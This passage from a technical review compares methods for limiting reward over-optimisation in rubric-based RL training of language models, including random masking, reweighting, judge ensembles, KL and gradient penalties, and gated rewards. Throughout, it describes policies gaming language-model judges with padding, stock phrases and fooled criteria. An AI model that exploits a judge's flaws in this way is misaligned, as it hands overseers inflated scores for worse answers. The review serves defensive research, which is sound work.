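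The last result is not good evidence for random masking. A mask with $f=0.5$ also makes a trick earn reward only half the time, but it does the same to correct answers. Suppose that a trick and a correct answer each earn 1. If the trick works half the time, its average reward falls to 0.5 while a correct answer still earns 1, so being correct becomes the better strategy. A random mask halves both averages and leaves them equal. To get the same protection from a mask, the trainer would have to drop the exploitable criteria more often than the reliable ones, which requires knowing which criteria are exploitable.

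Egashira and colleagues also alternated the flawed checker with a correct one. When they used the correct checker every tenth step, learning was delayed instead of plateauing. They had to use it every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Masking a rubric only alternates between different parts of the same judge's verdicts, and never brings in a correct judge.

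Lv and colleagues saw over-optimisation with a reward made of many small parts. They collected 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", and gave a reward of 0.025 for each appearance, up to a total of 1, without checking the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, close to the result with a correct checker, then declined because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space before giving a final answer. Randomly masking some of the phrases would probably not have prevented this, since rewarding any 20 of them encourages the same long-winded behaviour as rewarding all 40. Similarly, rubric dropout can't remove a weakness that most criteria share, such as the judge's tendency to reward length.

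Their experiments with reward models provide less evidence about over-optimisation, because GPT-4o and human raters compared the policies only after training and would have missed a peak followed by a decline. On open-ended questions, a reward model with 85% accuracy led to only slightly better answers than one with 75% accuracy (a net win rate of 4%), while one with 65% accuracy led to much worse answers.

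#### A cheap test of masking

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. They did one run with each of two judges. With Qwen3 4B as the judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. They call this consistent with over-optimisation but point out that the two curves come from different problems. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869.

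Adding a shared random mask to the 4B run would be a good test of rubric dropout. The judge already gives a verdict on every test, and executing the code provides an exact gold score, which avoids the doubts about using a second language model as the gold judge. Each run took about 64 hours on one H100, so running several seeds would be practical. Each problem would need more than three tests, or there would be too little to mask.

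### Taking turns between rewards

Training on one reward at a time is older than GRPO. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between two rewards from one mini-batch to the next, one for covering the important information and one for summaries that follow logically from the source. This alternation is in effect a mask that keeps exactly one reward, on a fixed schedule. If the updates are small, two consecutive batches push the policy in about the same direction as the sum of the two rewards would. Under GRPO, standardisation would also give both rewards equal influence, as it does when a mask keeps a single criterion.

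*DORB* replaces the fixed schedule with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose results aren't known in advance. Each option is a reward to optimise next, and the result is the model's performance on validation data. The algorithm, Exp3, chooses successful options more often but keeps trying the others.

This choice depends on the results of training, unlike a random mask, so the average reward is no longer fixed. If the validation score came from a gold judge, this could limit over-optimisation, because the bandit would choose a reward less often once optimising it stopped improving the answers. But if the validation score had the same flaws as the training rewards, the bandit would most often choose the rewards that are easiest to exploit.

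A trainer could also draw a different judge at each step. If the draw doesn't depend on the answers, the policy is again trained on a fixed average, here the average score of all the judges. Sampling would take less computation than running every judge at each step, but it could help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent judges. The survey also lists combining judges among the remedies not yet tested in reinforcement learning.

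### Training on fewer answers or tokens

An experiment can also choose at random which answers to use in the update, as in Lee and Lim's random control. This adds noise without favouring any kind of answer, so it gives no reason to expect less reward hacking.

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) generates many answers to a prompt and trains on the subset whose rewards vary the most, rather than on a random subset. The paper proves that this subset always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. If four of the ten invented rewards from the earlier batch are kept, the rule picks 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10. Their variance is 0.152, whereas four answers chosen at random have an average variance of 0.063. A random choice therefore loses much of the contrast that GRPO learns from. Deliberate selection is also risky, because the highest-scoring answers are the most likely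 to owe their scores to a judge's mistake.

*Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning* (2025) leaves some tokens out of training to save memory. Its method, S-GRPO, always trains on the tokens at the start of an answer, up to a cutoff, then includes each later token with a set probability until it reaches a maximum number. The scorer still grades the whole answer, so every trick gets the same reward as before, but the policy gets less training on how its answers end. Stock closing paragraphs and useful conclusions might therefore both spread more slowly than stock openings.

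## How does masking compare with other ways to limit over-optimisation?

Masking criteria takes fewer resources than most other remedies, but there is little evidence that it works better. The only direct comparison is with POW3R, a method that reweights criteria, and the test was too limited to show which is better. Other remedies add judges, penalise certain kinds of update, or withhold credit until an answer meets a trusted requirement. Some of these can address faults that random masking can't.

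### Reweighting criteria

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced POW3R in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*. It moves weight towards criteria on which the answers differ, because criteria on which all answers agree don't affect group-relative advantages. In samples from two models before rubric training, 17% to 26% of criteria passed every time and 20% to 33% never did. Together these criteria held about half of the weight.

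For each criterion, it takes the share of answers that pass, $p_k$, and computes a smoothed standard deviation, $g_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)+0.0001}$. It compares this with $\bar g$, the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or style:

$$\hat\alpha_k=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{g_k}{\bar g},\;0.67,\;1.5\right).$$

The criterion's weight is then multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards $\hat\alpha_k$ after each pass through the data. Each category keeps an equal share of the reward. Here is an invented category with three equally weighted criteria and 16 answers.

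| Answers that pass | 16 | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_k$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Target factor $\hat\alpha_k$ | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| Factor after one pass | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on a set of image questions and on HealthBench, with three models each. It had the best score in 24 of 30 comparisons. These are the HealthBench scores, averaged over three runs:

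| Model | Before training | Weighted sum | Equal category shares | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R beats the ordinary weighted sum by 2.5 points on average, but equal category shares alone account for 1.1 of those points. In an independent test, Yazdani and colleagues' method beat plain GRPO by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, so POW3R was about 0.9 points better than plain GRPO.

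Neither result shows whether POW3R limits over-optimisation. Tyagi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano as the judge in training and GPT-5.4-mini, a larger model from the same family, in testing, so the two judges may share biases. They also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, which may have kept the policies from drifting far enough to exploit the training judge.

The claim that POW3R needs 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps is hard to reconcile with the published method. The claim is based on the image questions. The settings there imply at most 32 prompts per step, so one pass through the 8,000 training prompts takes at least 250 steps. During that pass, every factor is 1 and POW3R gives the same reward as equal category shares. Yet POW3R reached a validation score of 46% at step 83 and had passed 50% by step 249, while equal category shares didn't reach 46% until step 332.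 Either the runs updated the factors earlier than the formula implies, or something else caused the early lead.

#### The direct comparison with dropout

Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter medical model with POW3R instead of dropout. The late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric baseline and 30.1% for 50% dropout. POW3R also had the highest overclaim of any run, at 42.2%. Its best checkpoint scored 31.0%, almost the same as the baseline's 31.2%, so the gap between their late scores arose as they declined from their peaks.

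Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts more weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. This is plausible, because answers differ most partway through a trick's spread from a few answers to most of them, but the same is true when a useful new behaviour spreads.

The comparison has one run per method. By the earlier rough estimate, two identical HealthBench runs can easily differ by 1.6 points, so the 1.2 points by which POW3R trailed the baseline could be noise. Its 3.1-point gap to dropout is more convincing, but that was measured against a 50% dropout rate, the best of the five tried. At 40%, dropout led POW3R by only 1.5 points.

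Yang and colleagues also changed the method. They reweighted each rubric as a whole because RubricHub has no category labels, and they applied the new factors immediately instead of smoothing them over several passes. The original version would have left every weight unchanged for most of the 600 steps, because the first pass through the data took up most of the run.

Without categories, POW3R also loses part of its effect. Taking weight away from criteria on which all answers agree then scales the remaining differences equally, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the change. POW3R can still shift weight among the criteria on which answers differ, but the upper limit of 1.5 on its weighting factor can prevent this too. If a group's average reward is above about 97%, the average $g_k$ is so low that every criterion on which the 16 answers differ gets the maximum factor, and the advantages are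 exactly those of the ordinary rubric.

The POW3R run's average reward late in training was 97.7%, so the method probably had no effect on many prompts by the time the gold scores were falling. Any harm it caused would have to come from earlier steps or from prompts with lower scores. The two papers share two authors, including Tyagi, which makes a misunderstanding of POW3R less likely but also means the comparison isn't independent. A fairer test would use rubrics with categories, several passes and several seeds.

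*Focal Reward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria with more room for improvement, so a criterion that every answer passes loses influence. This could favour the hardest useful requirements, but it could also favour requirements that the policy can meet only by fooling the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a fixed reweighting of medical criteria didn't help, and the score on separate physician-written criteria was 25.3, compared with 26.0 for the original weights.

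### Several judges or several sub-rubrics?

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models or judges. The trainer can average their scores or use only the lowest, which is called worst-case scoring. Suppose three judges give an honest answer 0.7 each, while a padded answer gets 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 because it fools the first judge. Training on the first judge's score alone favours the padded answer. The padded answer's average is 0.67 and its lowest score is 0.4, both below 0.7, so either way of combining the scores favours the honest answer.

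In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested conservative ensemble rules such as worst-case scoring, using a synthetic gold score like that of Gao and colleagues. These rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty reduced it further. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited mistakes that all the members made.

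A later method, *WARM* (2024), averages the parameters of several reward models into one model, so the trainer has to run only one during reinforcement learning. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that both ways of combining reward models reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ judges have errors with variance $s^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the variance of their average error is

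$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If nine judges reduce error variance only as much as two independent ones would, as Kohli estimated, $c$ is about 0.44. Three such judges would then cut the error variance by 37%, and adding more could never cut it by more than 56%. These figures describe random disagreement on ordinary answers, but optimising against the judges may lead the policy to the worst mistakes they share.

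Yang and colleagues describe sampled sub-rubrics as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra judge calls, but the comparison is misleading when the judge makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague warning as a clear one, the error affects every sub-rubric that contains that criterion. An ensemble of judges might outvote the mistake, but these sub-rubrics all use the same verdict, as if $c$ were 1.

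Averaging over sub-rubrics also adds no independent judgement when a criterion itself is poor, because the full rubric is already an average over its criteria. Worst-case scoring would give a different signal from the full rubric. For each answer, the trainer could use the judge's existing verdicts to compute the reward under every mask, then keep the lowest. In the fever rubric with three of six criteria kept, answer A would score 0.5, because the worst mask keeps its one failure and two light criteria. The other three answers would score 0, because each fails at least three criteria. This rewards answers with few gaps, but a wrongly accepted criterion still counts as met, and groups in which every answer scores 0 give no update. None of the rubric studies discussed here has published a test of this variant.

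Masking's clearest advantage is its low cost. Using three equally priced judges instead of one would triple the cost of judging, whereas masking leaves it unchanged. A trainer could reduce this cost by using the extra judges only for high-scoring answers, where mistakes do the most damage, but would then have to avoid comparing answers scored by different sets of judges.

### Penalties on distance and on sharpness

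A KL penalty restrains how far the policy's distribution moves from the reference model. It can do this even when the scorer is accurate, and it can slow reward hacking because most exploits require some movement. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the movement improves the answer.

In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 restored the score on physician-written criteria, but it also moved the rubric score and answer length back towards those of the untrained model. The penalty prevented the damage mostly by preventing learning, which fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. A smaller coefficient might offer a better compromise, but the penalty would still apply to useful and harmful changes alike.

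Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose a different restraint in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They penalise the size of the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]\big\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, not a dropout rate. A large gradient means a small change to the model would change the expected reward a lot. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes have little effect on the expected reward, however far those regions are from the reference model.

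Their argument for why this should reduce hacking has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient steers training towards a flat maximum.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy seldom writes two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar answers deserve similar true rewards, a large difference between their proxy rewards must be an error, so avoiding such pairs keeps the proxy more accurate.

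For the third step, they prove a lower bound on the proxy's excess loss when it predicts which of two answers people prefer:

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P.$$

$P$ is the probability that two sampled answers are within distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, and $L\delta$ is the most their true rewards can differ. The function $\sigma$ turns a reward difference into a probability of preference. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=0.1$, the excess loss is at least 0.013. Halving $P$ halves this minimum, but the actual loss may not fall.

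In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as a judge that could see the correct answer. The true reward continued to improve with the penalty, but collapsed without it as the policy began to exploit the judge and the gradient grew. They report that gradient regularisation also beat a KL penalty in training on human preferences, and that it kept a policy from focusing too much on format when a fixed rule scored mathematics answers.

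This is more direct evidence of reduced judge exploitation than there is for masking, because answers to school mathematics problems are easy to check. But the models are small, and rubric judges usually have no answer key. The theory also assumes continuous answers with a meaningful distance between them, and Ackermann and colleagues say it doesn't rule out a flat region where the proxy is wrong. A stock layout that a judge accepts in hundreds of slightly different forms might be such a region.

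To estimate the effect of the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. This roughly doubles the gradient computation but requires no extra answers or judge calls. It also adds a penalty strength and a step size to tune.

Masking might have a weak version of the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary stochastic gradient descent implicitly favours smaller gradients, and a mask makes the updates noisier. It is unknown whether this extra noise leads to flatter regions in language-model training. Recording full-rubric gradient norms in runs with and without masking would be an easy first check.

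### Making credit conditional

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an important requirement by meeting several easy ones. Masking still allows this, because each sub-rubric is also a weighted sum. A gate prevents it by withholding credit for some requirements until the answer meets another.

Li and colleagues studied the problem with two rewards, such as one for a correct mathematics answer and one for a short answer. In their simplified model, the policy can favour either brevity or correctness. If it favours brevity, it always earns the brevity reward and its answer is correct with probability $\eta$. If it favours correctness, it earns the brevity reward with probability $\eta$ and its answer is correct with probability $\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$.

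With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, favouring correctness gives a right answer 91% of the time, and favouring brevity only 10%. But the expected sum of the rewards is higher for favouring brevity (1.10) than for favouring correctness (1.01). Li and colleagues prove that average GRPO updates eventually lead the policy to favour brevity, whatever its starting point. Both rewards are accurate here, and the problem comes from adding them as if they were interchangeable.

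Random masking would not fix this example. A mask that randomly keeps one of the two rewards pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as MO-GRPO, and Li and colleagues show that MO-GRPO also ends up favouring brevity in their model. MO-GRPO reduced hacking in the translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues because it strengthened a neglected reward, but in this example it still gives the easy reward as much influence as the important one.

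Their remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives credit for the secondary reward only when the answer also earns the trusted one, called the anchor. A simple reward of this kind is

$$R=R_P\,(1+\lambda R_A),$$

where $R_P$ is the anchor, $R_A$ the secondary reward and $\lambda$ a positive bonus. With $\lambda=1$ in the same example, favouring correctness earns 1.01 on average and favouring brevity only 0.20. A short wrong answer now earns nothing, while a short correct one still earns more than a long correct one.

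To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, reasoning that easily exploited rewards cause large shifts towards shortcuts. This heuristic picked correctness in all their settings, but it might fail when a good reward requires a large change because the model lacks a useful skill, or when a flawed reward requires almost no change because the model already does what it rewards.

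The method was tested on mathematics and programming with Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. On Qwen3-4B with a brevity reward, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts was 0.581 with the gate and 0.220 with the sum. Answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on the secondary reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

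A random mask sometimes drops the most important criterion, such as the right dose in the fever rubric, whereas a gate always enforces it. If a gate used the dose as its anchor, answers C and D would score 0 at every step. A trainer could combine the two methods by always keeping the anchor, randomly dropping some of the other criteria, and giving credit for the remaining ones only when the answer meets the anchor.

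Rubrics make it harder to choose an anchor, though. Criteria differ from prompt to prompt, so the trainer can't run a short training test on each. A language model also judges the anchor, and if the policy learns to fool it on that criterion, every other point becomes available. The mathematics experiments had a reliable check of correctness, which medical and scientific rubrics usually lack.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a related method that needs no single anchor. ProRubric sorts criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Suppose a group has three independent criteria. If the policy meets two of them half the time each, meeting the third earns the group's credit only 25% of the time. This rises to 81% if the policy meets each of those two 90% of the time. An isolated detail therefore earns little credit on average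 until the policy usually meets the rest of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Physician-written criteria | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

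Each trained result averages three seeds. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physician-written criteria. ProRubric did slightly better, but a single overall score and a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did just as well. The benefit may therefore come from judging criteria together, with or without a strict gate. Training still made the answers much worse on the physician-written criteria. There is no corresponding score for dropout, so these gains can't be compared with those of Yang and colleagues.

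### Which fault each method can address

The table omits early stopping and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which can be combined with several of these methods. "Can address" means that a method's mechanism is suited to the fault, even if the method has not been shown to work.

| Method | What it changes | Extra cost | Gameable criterion | Faulty judge | Drift from reference model | Tested against masking |
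|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random criterion mask | Which criteria count at each step | Almost none | Possibly, by slowing the exploit | No, every mask uses the same verdicts | No direct limit | – |
| POW3R | Weights, towards criteria on which answers differ | Almost none | Uncertain, may strengthen the exploit | No | No | Yes, one run of a modified version |
| Ensemble of judges | Who scores each answer | Roughly one extra judging bill per added judge | Only if some judges reject the exploit | Yes, for mistakes they don't share | No direct limit | No test found |
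| KL penalty | How far the policy can move | Reference-model probabilities and one coefficient | Indirectly, by limiting movement | Indirectly | Yes | No test found |
| Gradient regularisation | How sharply reward changes with the parameters | About one extra gradient calculation per update | Yes, if the exploit depends on a sharp change | Yes, with the same condition | No direct limit | No test found |
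| Trust-Anchored Gating | When secondary rewards count | A short training run per reward to choose the anchor | Yes, if the anchor is reliable | No, if the judge misgrades the anchor | No direct limit | No test found |
| ProRubric | Which criteria must hold together | One rewriting of each rubric before training | Yes, if others in the group are hard to game | Only partly | No direct limit | No test found |
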